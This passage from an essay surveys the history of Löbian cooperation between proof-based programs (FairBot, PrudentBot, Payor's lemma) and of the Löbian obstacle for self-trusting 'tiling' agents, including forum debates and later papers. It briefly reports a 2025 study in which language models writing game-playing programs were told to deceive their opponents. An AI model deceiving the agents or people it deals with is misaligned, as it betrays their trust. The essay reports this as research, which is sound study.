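In the second puzzle, each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that both will make the same move. Slepnev meant this to formalise a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed for the prisoner's dilemma. He believed that the programs would cooperate even if their code was quite different, but he was unsure of his proof. In *AI Cooperation in Practice*, Slepnev (2010) told readers that he had studied the relevant logic for only four days and was posting because he hoped someone else would find the correct answers if his were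 wrong.

This step depended on readers more than any other step did. Vladimir Nesov asked for the full proofs, and Slepnev put them on the LessWrong wiki and thanked the people who had checked them. One reader asked how Slepnev knew that all the intermediate proofs would fit under the length limit, which nobody answered properly until years later.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues named a slightly simpler program FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. They credit Slepnev with proving that two FairBots cooperate. Suppose two people have written FairBot in different ways. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. As before, □A means that PA proves A.

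1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of A. PA can verify this from the code, so PA ⊢ □A → B. In the same way, PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. Together these give PA ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A and B.

Both proofs therefore exist, so each program finds the one it searches for and cooperates. As long as PA proves only true statements, no program can exploit a FairBot by defecting while the FairBot cooperates.

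The two programs cooperate rather than defect because they search for proofs of cooperation. Oesterheld noted that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If each program instead defected on finding a proof that the other defects, the same argument would show that both defect.

The table shows how many dollars the program on the left earns against each opponent. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

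| Your program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No program earns more than $3 against a FairBot, so two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. Unlike CliqueBots, they cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. FairBot's one bad result in the table is against CooperateBot, where it earns $3 but could have earned $4.

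### A private list and an unfinished paper

Much of the discussion after 2010 took place on the private decision theory mailing list. Slepnev shared a sample of it on LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem*, which describes a version of Newcomb's problem that came from Gary Drescher. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor, so it treats the prediction as already settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent with less computing power might have done better.

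Slepnev asked whether LessWrong could help with such problems, and added, "Or should we keep working as a small clique?" One reader favoured moving to the forum, partly because the clique could go weeks or a month between emails. Another could not contribute to the mathematics but said they had stayed on the site because of Slepnev's posts. By May 2014 the list was dormant, according to Nesov's comment under *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*.

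Slepnev also tried to turn his result into an academic paper and posted sections of the draft as *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, admitting that he had "no clue about academic writing". The draft included, without proof, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A reader called Twan found several gaps in how Slepnev had counted symbols. For example, Slepnev had assumed that a proof about a program grows slowly as the program gets longer, but that depends on how efficiently proofs can be written in the formal system. Slepnev agreed that he needed to state this as an assumption. Another reader pointed out that Slepnev's first result looked like a special case of an existing general theorem in game theory about which outcomes can be equilibria. Slepnev mentioned in reply that a third reader had refuted the version of a related result for more than two players.

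All this was useful, unpaid refereeing, but it didn't produce a paper, and Barasz and colleagues had to cite Slepnev's work as an unpublished draft.

### PrudentBot and the 2013 workshop

The paper that did appear came out of MIRI's April 2013 workshop. Its six authors were Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a notice for a later workshop, MIRI (2014) listed two of them at Google, three at universities and only Yudkowsky at MIRI.

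Their main addition was PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it finds both a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so it fails the second test, and PrudentBot defects against it and earns $4. PrudentBot does as well as FairBot against the other programs in the table, and it also cooperates with itself.

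PrudentBot searches for the second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this stronger system to prove, for example, that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if it were inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists therefore amounts to showing that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do and PA+1 can do in one step.

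Barasz and colleagues proved that this kind of agent must test its opponent against a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose the agent considers only what it can prove about how the opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does, so the agent can't distinguish the two and cooperates with both.

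Barasz and colleagues disagreed with people who would consider it a virtue to cooperate with CooperateBot. They joked that the common cold virus could have mutated and put you in hospital but didn't, and that you don't owe it the favour of infecting your friends in return. Their more serious point was that anything that doesn't respond to predictions of your behaviour can look like a CooperateBot. They could not show that PrudentBot is the best program of its kind, because for any program someone can write an opponent that specifically punishes it, and they found no useful definition of "best" that avoids such problems.

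LaVictoire explained in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, his LessWrong announcement of the preprint, that the group found PrudentBot only after Bárász and Herreshoff had written software to work out how two such agents would play. An earlier candidate that LaVictoire had posted on the forum could not cooperate with FairBot. PrudentBot thus came from joint work at a closed meeting, though that work built on a public result.

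LessWrong readers then reviewed the preprint. One asked for a reference to Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can refer to its own code, and another was confused about whether FairBot was a program or a formula. The January 2014 version includes the reference and explains the notation. Readers also proposed alternatives to PrudentBot and pointed out further obstacles to defining a best program, but the main theorems stood.

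### Proofs of limited length

No one could run FairBot as defined above, because its search never ends if no proof exists. Barasz and colleagues dealt with this in a few sentences, saying that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and that interested readers could construct the algorithms themselves. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who later worked at MIRI, wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that his biggest complaint about the paper was that its agents were "not actually algorithms".

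Suppose FairBot searches only proofs of up to k symbols. PA can then prove that a *short* proof of cooperation would make FairBot cooperate. But Löb's theorem requires PA to prove this for a proof of *any* length, and a proof longer than k symbols has no effect on FairBot. A LessWrong reader had raised the same objection to the 2013 preprint, then withdrawn it after seeing how one might adapt Löb's proof. Others also told Critch that they expected the result to hold. He wrote in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false," so their expectation did not reassure him.

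He then wrote the proof. His theorem concerns a statement P(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose a formal system can prove that, for every large enough k, a proof of P(k) within a length limit would make P(k) true. If the limit grows fast enough as k increases, the system can also prove P(k) for every large enough k. For FairBot, P(k) is the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. Writing k takes only about as many symbols as k has digits, so the length of a proof about the two programs can grow much more slowly than the limit. Once k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it. The two programs don't need to have the same limit.

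Critch posted the paper as a preprint in February 2016. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) was published online on 2 April 2019 in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, where Löb's theorem had first appeared. MIRI announced the publication only in late 2020, in a newsletter notice it called belated. Anyone could read and use the result during the three years between preprint and journal, so the delay probably did the field little harm.

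The open preprint also drew at least one objection from outside. In a note crediting Miëtek Bak with the idea, Patrick Stevens argued that "large enough" might hide a problem. The axioms of arithmetic cannot rule out non-standard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. If only those were large enough, no real program could search far enough to cooperate. The worry seems to disappear if the formal system is sound, because if a sound system proves that a large enough number exists, then an ordinary one does. But the theorem doesn't say how large k must be.

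### Payor's lemma

In February 2023, Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, presented a simpler route to cooperation. It relies on a lemma by James Payor:

**If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.**

Here x might be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because if x is true, any conditional ending in x is true.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from x is provable if x is.
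3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), because line 4 is now itself proved.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch estimated that a proof using Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines. The proof using Payor's lemma is shorter because it doesn't need the self-referential sentence on which Löb's proof depends. It also uses a different kind of agent, which cooperates if it can prove that a proof of universal cooperation would be enough to make everyone cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it.

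Forum readers quickly supplied another proof, and one reader showed that a two-player version of the agent is unexploitable. A more sceptical reader noticed that each agent would also cooperate if it could prove that *no* proof of universal cooperation existed, since the conditional would then be trivially true, and this sounded self-destructive. Payor replied that this can never happen, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that a statement has no proof of any length. When someone asked about programs with limited resources, Critch sketched a version of the lemma for short, medium and long proofs but had not yet worked out the details. Another reader said academics should be able to cite the result and wondered how they would.

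The lemma may be useful beyond proof-based agents. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, an earlier forum post, recounts that when MIRI moved from proofs to probabilities, it partly avoided the problems Löb's theorem causes for self-trust but lost the cooperation the theorem had made possible. Payor's lemma uses only two basic rules about provability, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* tries to extend it to a logic of probabilities.

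### Simulation instead of proof

Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but doubts that people can prove much about the programs they would meet in practice. His alternative fixes the naive idea of running the opponent's code. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another simulation, and every program above it copies that move.

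If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 levels of simulation on average. The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. In the dollar game, DefectBot would earn 0.05 × $4 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.15 against it, still far less than the $3 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program also cooperates with proof-based FairBots, so people who prefer different methods can still write programs that cooperate with each other.

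Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, worked out which outcomes such programs can sustain. When they presented the paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, a game theorist found it odd that nobody had formally defined the "robustness" that all this work is meant to achieve. Oesterheld accepted that it remains an intuitive notion, which forum readers had been comfortable with for more than a decade.

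### Open-source games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this subject open-source game theory, and language models have begun to play the games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first asked models to read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict which would always cooperate with a cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time. They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. After each match of ten rounds, each copy could read the other's code and rewrite its own. Models that were told to deceive their opponents did not earn substantially more than those opponents. The programs inspected each other's text and history of play, so the experiment provides little evidence about Löbian cooperation, but it suggests that the basic setting is no longer hypothetical.

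FairBot has become a standard example. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's equilibrium from Löb's theorem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, to check the theory for programs with limited proof searches. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code. Some of the programs the team studied came from a tournament that a LessWrong user ran in 2013.

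Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when FairBot plays its mirror image, a problem that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022. The mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each program into the other, and turns every proof about them into an equally long proof about the swapped programs. The two must therefore make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, it defects while its mirror image cooperates.

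Other matches remain undecided because of the same difficulty that led PrudentBot's inventors to use PA+1. Some programs need a proof that another program's search will fail. When the searches have length limits, moving to a stronger system no longer helps, and nobody knows whether the failure of a search of a given length can be proved in about that length. The 2014 paper's claim that all its theorems would carry over to real algorithms "with the right parameters" was therefore less routine than it sounded.

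Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, opens its technical part with FairBot. Levine asks how large k must be before two real copies cooperate, and suggests starting with a weak formal system and two particular programs and tabulating the smallest k that works. He also refers to a "repaired" version of Critch's cooperation argument, and lists one condition of Critch's theorem as still needing to be checked for any specific system. Readers can send solutions and corrections to a public collection of problems, much as Slepnev invited strangers to do in 2010.

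## The Löbian obstacle: why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, but it also stops a proof-based agent from trusting a successor that reasons the same way. This is the precise form of Deep Thought 1.0's problem with version 2.0. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called it the Löbian obstacle. In June 2013 they released a draft paper on it, about 20,000 words long, through the LessWrong post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, and invited readers to report mathematical errors in the comments. They had already refined the work at two MIRI workshops with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano.

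A tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, which then approve the construction of similar agents, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor. Each new agent has to share the original's goals as well as its way of reasoning.

### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose agent A takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe, meaning that it either changes nothing important or achieves A's goal. A wants to build agent B, which will follow the same rule and use the same system. Building B is an action, so A needs a proof in T that this is safe.

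1. A can read B's code, so T proves that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. A does not know which actions B will take. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle" requires A to trust B without predicting its every move.
3. A therefore has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe" for every action b that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only if T already proves that b is safe.

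If T proved this conditional for every b, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If T proved "if T proves P, then P" for every statement P, it would prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, A cannot approve B this way. This is odd, because A would act on the same proof if it had found the proof itself.

### A chain that runs out

An obvious way around the obstacle is for A to use a stronger system than B. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be PA plus the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every statement P, including statements about an arbitrary number. T₂ is built from T₁ in the same way, and T₃ from T₂. Löb's theorem allows this because each system has such axioms only for the systems below it.

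| Agent | System it uses | Strongest of these systems it can trust | Successor it can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂ | Second agent |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ | Third agent |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ (PA) | Fourth agent |
| Fourth | T₀ (PA) | None | None that uses PA |

The first agent can approve the second because T₃ proves that whatever T₂ proves is true, and this covers the second agent's decision to build the third. After three constructions, the fourth agent can trust only agents that use a theory weaker than PA.

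Starting with a higher system delays the end of the chain but does not prevent it. An agent could use a system above every system in the sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, …, but its successor must use a particular one of them. If it uses the one numbered 1,000,000, the chain reaches PA after a million more steps. Logicians can continue the numbering with infinite ordinals, but the chain still ends because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

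The successors also get worse at mathematics, the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve. In a game that logicians have studied, you fight a hydra, a branching tree that grows new heads when you cut one off. Every way of playing eventually kills every hydra. PA can prove this for hydras of any one height but not for all heights at once. T₁ can prove it for all heights, because it can assume that all those separate PA proofs are right. The third agent in the table can therefore prove that every hydra dies, but the successor it builds cannot.

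### Two partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for endless chains in which no agent falls below a fixed strength. One idea is to number the systems upwards, so that S₀ trusts S₁, S₁ trusts S₂, and so on, and none trusts itself. The simplest version fails because all the systems have the same form, so adding 1 to every index turns any proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁. S₀ can prove this, and because it trusts S₁, it ends up trusting its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it is then inconsistent.

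The draft included a repair that forum users called Marcello's waterfall, after Herreshoff. In this version, Sₙ trusts Sₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. An agent can check this for any particular n by a finite computation, so each agent can build the next. But if S₀ is built on PA, it can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent. S₀ therefore can't shift all the indices at once, which removes the inconsistency.

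However, S₀ proves a false statement. It proves that if the condition held for every n, the earlier argument would lead to a contradiction, so the condition fails for some n and ZF is therefore inconsistent. Like PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", S₀ is consistent but unsound, assuming that ZF is consistent. An unsound theory is a poor basis for a rational agent, but the construction shows that an endless chain is possible.

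Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which the draft also covers, gives every agent the same system. Call it T*. It consists of PA, a symbol κ for some whole number about which the system knows almost nothing, and this rule for every statement P that may mention κ:

**If κ > 0 and T\* proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).**

An agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs after lowering κ by 1. The axioms are true whatever whole number κ stands for, by the following induction:

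- If κ is 0, the rule makes no claim, so all the axioms are true.
- Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything T\* proves is true when κ is n. If κ is n + 1 instead, the rule claims only that what T\* proves is true of n, which is correct. So the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1.

Each agent acts when it can prove that an action is safe for the next κ steps. If its successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. Adding the step it takes to build the successor brings the total back to κ, so no agent in the chain is weaker than its builder. Since κ could be any number, an outside observer can conclude that the agents stay safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves can never even prove that κ is positive. It is also hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that believed this system.

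Others tried to build on the idea. One paper applied a related method, model polymorphism, to a working theorem prover. A May 2014 post listed on LessWrong's *tiling agents* page extended parametric polymorphism to infinite ordinals. Its author later found the ordinal version was wrong and added a note at the top.

### The procrastination problem

Suppose an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day it can either press the button or build a copy of itself and leave the job to the copy. Suppose also that the agents somehow share a system that lets each one fully trust the next, the ideal that the last two constructions tried to approximate.

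The first agent then reasons that its copy will act only if the copy proves that the button will get pressed, and that whatever the copy proves is true. It concludes that if it builds the copy, the button will get pressed, so it doesn't have to press the button itself. The copy reasons the same way about its own copy, and no agent ever presses the button. Every agent in the chain has proved something false, so the shared system is unsound.

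Some readers doubted that this mattered. One pointed out, in a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, that the argument has an inductive step but no base case, since each agent relies on the next and there is no last one. In a finite universe, or if the first agent limits how often its successors may pass the job on, some agent will press the button. The reader asked whether agents could ever pass the job on endlessly in real life.

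Another suggestion was to give agents only goals for which the distant future makes almost no difference. With such goals, putting off pressing the button for ever can't look nearly as good as pressing it. But a forum user who favoured this restriction wondered whether people want it, since it implies that a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends.

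The procrastination problem helps to explain why the two escapes look so strange. Any system that let agents trust their successors completely would also let them postpone acting forever, so a consistent system has to limit that trust. In Fallenstein's version, κ acts as a limit on the number of handovers, though no agent learns what the limit is.

### Weaver's assertibility

Nik Weaver is a professor of mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis, known mainly for his work in functional analysis. He had been writing about truth and circularity since 2009 out of an interest in the foundations of mathematics. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, he recalled reading Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and immediately thinking that his ideas should be relevant. He discussed the subject with participants in a MIRI workshop that December,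 and his preprint is dated 20 December, about six months after the LessWrong draft. Within days a LessWrong reader had summarised the preprint and urged someone "working on the real math" to look at it.

Weaver's example in the interview is a man who wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that it won't blow up. He writes a program to work out the tedious proof, and the program reports success. He now knows that there is a proof that the ship won't blow up, but by Löb's theorem he can't conclude that it won't. He has to check the proof line by line, although he already knows that it will turn out to be valid.

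One remedy is to let him build the ship if he knows that it is safe or knows that a proof of its safety exists. But suppose he can show that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis (then an open problem) is true, and that a proof of its safety exists if the hypothesis is false. He then knows that the ship is either safe or provably safe, but not which, so he still can't build it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) credits this version of the problem to Cameron Freer.

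In the preprint, Weaver also answers a question from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who had asked whether someone could design a system S such that whenever S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". He answers no for any consistent system that contains PA. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof in S of 0 = 1". S can prove that if n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check will prove A(n), and that if n does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves "for every n, S proves A(n)". If S had the desired property, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

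Weaver's remedy was to let agents act on a weaker condition than truth. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible". His axioms include these:

- If A, then W(A).
- W(A or B) holds exactly when W(A) or W(B) does.
- W(for every n, A(n)) holds exactly when W(A(n)) does for every n.
- If W(A → B) and W(A), then W(B).

He left out the principle "if W(A), then A" because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that relied on the principle itself. He also left out the law of excluded middle for statements that involve W, so you can't assume that each statement is either assertible or not.

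These omissions keep the system consistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L is true, then W(L) follows from the first axiom, which contradicts L. So L is false. In ordinary logic you would then conclude that L is assertible and run into a paradox, but here you can conclude only that "it is not the case that L is not assertible". If you added "if W(L), then L", the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. But that is L itself, so you would have a contradiction.

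Weaver added these axioms to PA, along with one stating that all the other axioms are assertible. The resulting system proves that everything it proves is assertible, by going through a proof line by line and checking that each step preserves assertibility. It can even prove that its own consistency is assertible. Neither result conflicts with Gödel's or Löb's theorem, since the system can't infer A from W(A).

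The man with the spaceship can now build it. Its safety is assertible if the ship is safe, and also if there is a proof that it is safe, so he needn't know which is the case. Weaver showed that, for arithmetic, this weaker condition can't let an agent act on a falsehood. If the system's starting axioms are true, it never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that the statement is assertible, and so on to any depth.

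Building successors is still difficult. Let B be the statement that the ship won't blow up, and let W⁹(B) be B with nine W's in front of it. An agent that accepts W⁹(B) can build a successor that requires W⁸(B), because if the successor proves W⁸(B), then W⁸(B) is assertible, which is exactly W⁹(B). The successor can then build an agent that requires W⁷(B), and so on. This chain also runs out, but here the agents lose permission to act rather than losing axioms.

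To make the chain endless, Weaver replaced 9 with a nonstandard number κ, which is larger than every ordinary whole number. The first agent requires κ W's, the next requires κ − 1, and the count doesn't reach zero in any finite number of steps. All the agents are equally strong, since replacing κ with κ + 1 in any agent turns it into its predecessor.

Weaver suspected that any solution would need something nonstandard. By the time of the interview, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong had proved a theorem that made this precise. Weaver linked it to procrastination, saying it isn't clear that you *should* be allowed to hand your goals to an exact copy of yourself, since the copy might do the same. He liked Fallenstein's approach best of those available, but he told MIRI that "something essential is missing from our current problem description", and he wanted people to look for ways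 to change it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft reached Weaver, a mathematician who had done relevant work for years. He answered one of its questions, contributed a new method and doubted whether they had posed the problem correctly. He also kept developing the method as pure logic. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), he combined assertibility with an ordinary notion of truth and proved that the combination is consistent. He had to add a notion of meaningfulness because sentences about their own truth don't always have a clear meaning.

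### Does a self-improving machine need proofs?

Many comments on the 2013 draft were about whether the problem was worth solving. One reader compared the paper to a study of how to stop China's GDP from falling, since the Chinese economy is also a powerful system that improves itself. The reader argued that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would probably be irrelevant. The reader expected the first generally intelligent machine to consist of many interacting modules, like a human mind, and thought people would learn to make it safe by experiment, as engineers had with bridges.

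Yudkowsky replied that mathematical ideas carry over from one model to another. He said he would also be interested if someone showed how an economy could build another economy while holding the prices of the most basic goods constant. He hoped the paper would help people state exactly what its agents could not do, and said that a list of five important properties they lacked would make the whole effort worthwhile. But he couldn't make sense of the reader's position and eventually recommended an AI textbook, and the reader suggested a more diplomatic way to word this.

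A graduate student in machine learning objected that existing AI programs modify themselves whenever they learn, so there was no reason to treat self-modification as a separate subject. The student doubted that an AI could prove its modifications safe, or that it would need to, but thought it reasonable for people with different intuitions to pursue different research.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had already given the main argument for proofs, which is about long chains of modifications. Suppose a machine rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 63 per cent. Testing can hardly show that the risk from a single rewrite is lower than one in a billion. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because if the axioms are true, a billion correct proofs are as reliable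 as one.

Someone answered that the risks could keep shrinking. If they were 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total would be less than 2 per cent. Another commenter asked what would make them fall so fast. The graduate student proposed tying the risks together with martingales, a tool from probability theory. Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilisation that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies if that share reaches zero. If its expected share never falls from one step to the next, its chance of surviving for ever is at least as large as its starting share, so a civilisation that starts with 99 per cent has at least a 99 per cent chance. Fallenstein thought this restated the problem without solving it, since it left open how to keep the expected share from falling. The student considered the restatement useful because it suggested a rule that an AI may take a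 risk only when it expects to learn enough to reduce its later risks.

In another LessWrong exchange, a defender of the research considered a careful human whose mind runs on a computer and who makes billions of small changes to it in order to become superintelligent. The defender expected that, without formal proofs, this person would either end up with different values or stop early for lack of confidence. The defender said that a convincing case that ordinary human reasoning would be enough would make the Löbian obstacle seem much less important in practice.

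Nobody supplied that case. But the argument for proofs is much weaker without the assumption that an advanced AI would have to make billions of changes of its own, any one of which could be fatal, and nobody showed that this assumption was true.

### Trust as a belief outside the logic

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later LessWrong post, a newcomer to AI safety argued that the obstacle comes from looking for trust within the formal system itself. The system's symbols have no meaning until someone connects them to the world, so the system alone can't guarantee that its conclusions are true. A chess program whose rules omit castling will reach false conclusions even though Löb's theorem isn't involved. Humans can't prove their own reasoning sound either. They believe that it is, test the belief against experience and revise it when it fails. An agent with such a belief about its own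 logic could extend the same trust to anyone else's proofs in that logic.

A commenter replied that an agent with this belief is in effect using a stronger system, L plus "L is sound". It can trust an agent that uses L alone, but not one that, like itself, also has the belief. If the belief covers both L and itself, the agent is usually inconsistent. The poster answered that A can trust B's proofs even if B doesn't have the belief. The commenter kept asking what the new agent would do differently from the one in the 2013 paper and never got an answer that satisfied them.

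The commenter was right about tiling. L with the added belief is related to L as T₁ is to T₀ in the table above, so the proposal gives one step of trust. One step is enough if B only proves things for A. If B must also build a successor that relies on L, B needs the belief too, and the obstacle returns.

### One researcher and a call for help

On 1 November 2024 Abram Demski, who had defended FDT against MacAskill, posted a call for collaborators on tiling. He wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on the problem, and that newcomers would have to learn many unpublished results and ideas from him. He had no funding for the project but offered to mentor people who could spend ten hours a week on it from January to April. Nate Soares had announced a tiling solution in 2018, when MIRI was keeping most of its results internal. LessWrong lists two announcements of a lecture series by Demski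 on tiling in January 2025.

Demski told a reader of the call that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He preferred to study agents that maximise expected value and reason with probabilities, to which the theorem does not directly apply. Armstrong had made this point in 2013, the same year that *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced LessWrong readers to Christiano's probabilistic approach. Demski, the last active researcher on tiling, had thus come to agree with some of the 2013 critics about proofs, though he still thought the general problem was central to AI safety.

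In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition makes no reference to proof. They apply it to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), for which they knew of no published tiling theorem.

Their theorem for Dai's repaired version, in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, has a short proof. If the world rewards agents only for their outward behaviour, then for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself. Demski and his co-authors found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself.

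Dai's original version, which chooses one action at a time, does have to, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you twice offer an agent a red button and a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice and telling it which round it is in. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance of its other self pressing red is p, then red is worth $5 × p and green is worth $10 × (1 − p). It presses red whenever p is more than two thirds, and would gain by turning itself into the repaired version.

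The original version tiles if you assume that such traps never arise. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it nearly amounts to assuming that the agent's later decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions and describe all their results as sketches.

### A small result, thirteen years late

James Payor, whose lemma had simplified the theory of cooperating programs, went back to proofs in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He started from a puzzle that Vladimir Slepnev had posted in 2017 as *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. In the puzzle, you either ask a program whether it would like some chocolate, or show it another program's code and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program wins if it takes the chocolate and every program in every chain of successors does too.

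The natural design is a program that takes the chocolate and accepts any successor it can prove to be a winner. To accept a copy of itself, the program must prove that the copy wins, so it needs to prove "if there is a proof that Y wins, then Y wins" for every program Y. If Y refuses chocolate, Y loses, so the program would have to prove that no proof shows Y winning. That would prove the consistency of the program's own formal system, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

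Payor changed the condition so that a program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good. This definition refers to itself only inside "there is a proof", which makes it legitimate for the same reason as the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof. Suppose a program takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when there is a proof that the successor is good. Its code guarantees that it meets the definition, so it can prove itself good and accept a copy of itself. Payor summarises this on his website as a proof-based agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions.

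If the formal system is sound, every good program is also a winner. The program itself can't prove this, because the proof would require the kind of trust in its own system that Löb's theorem rules out. Like Weaver, Payor avoided the obstacle by weakening the requirement. The program only has to establish that a proof will exist each time a successor appears.

He called the result brittle because the program rejects a successor that checks only for a proof that *there is a proof* that the next program is good, although such a successor is harmless if the system is sound. The trick also works only because the successor searches for proofs at just the right point. One reader objected that the definition of "good" might have infinitely many solutions, so agents with different solutions would not trust each other. The reader withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all the solutions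 are provably equivalent.

Payor wrote that the idea was not new and linked to a forum comment from 13 years earlier by a user called Giles. Another participant in an old comment thread had already suspected that Giles's idea was an instance of parametric polymorphism. Giles's comment was still on LessWrong with its date and his username, so Payor could credit him and readers could compare the two versions. Payor could not have credited the unpublished results Demski mentioned unless someone had told him about them. Although Giles's idea was still available, it had not stayed in use. Even Payor, who already had a well-known result in the area, described himself as very late to the party and asked readers for references to the literature.

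## The 2013 draft on probability and truth, corrected by its readers

Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, tried to get around Löb's theorem by replacing proof with probability. He developed the idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in a draft titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI released it on 22 March 2013, three months before the tiling draft, and the group posted a revised version within four days.

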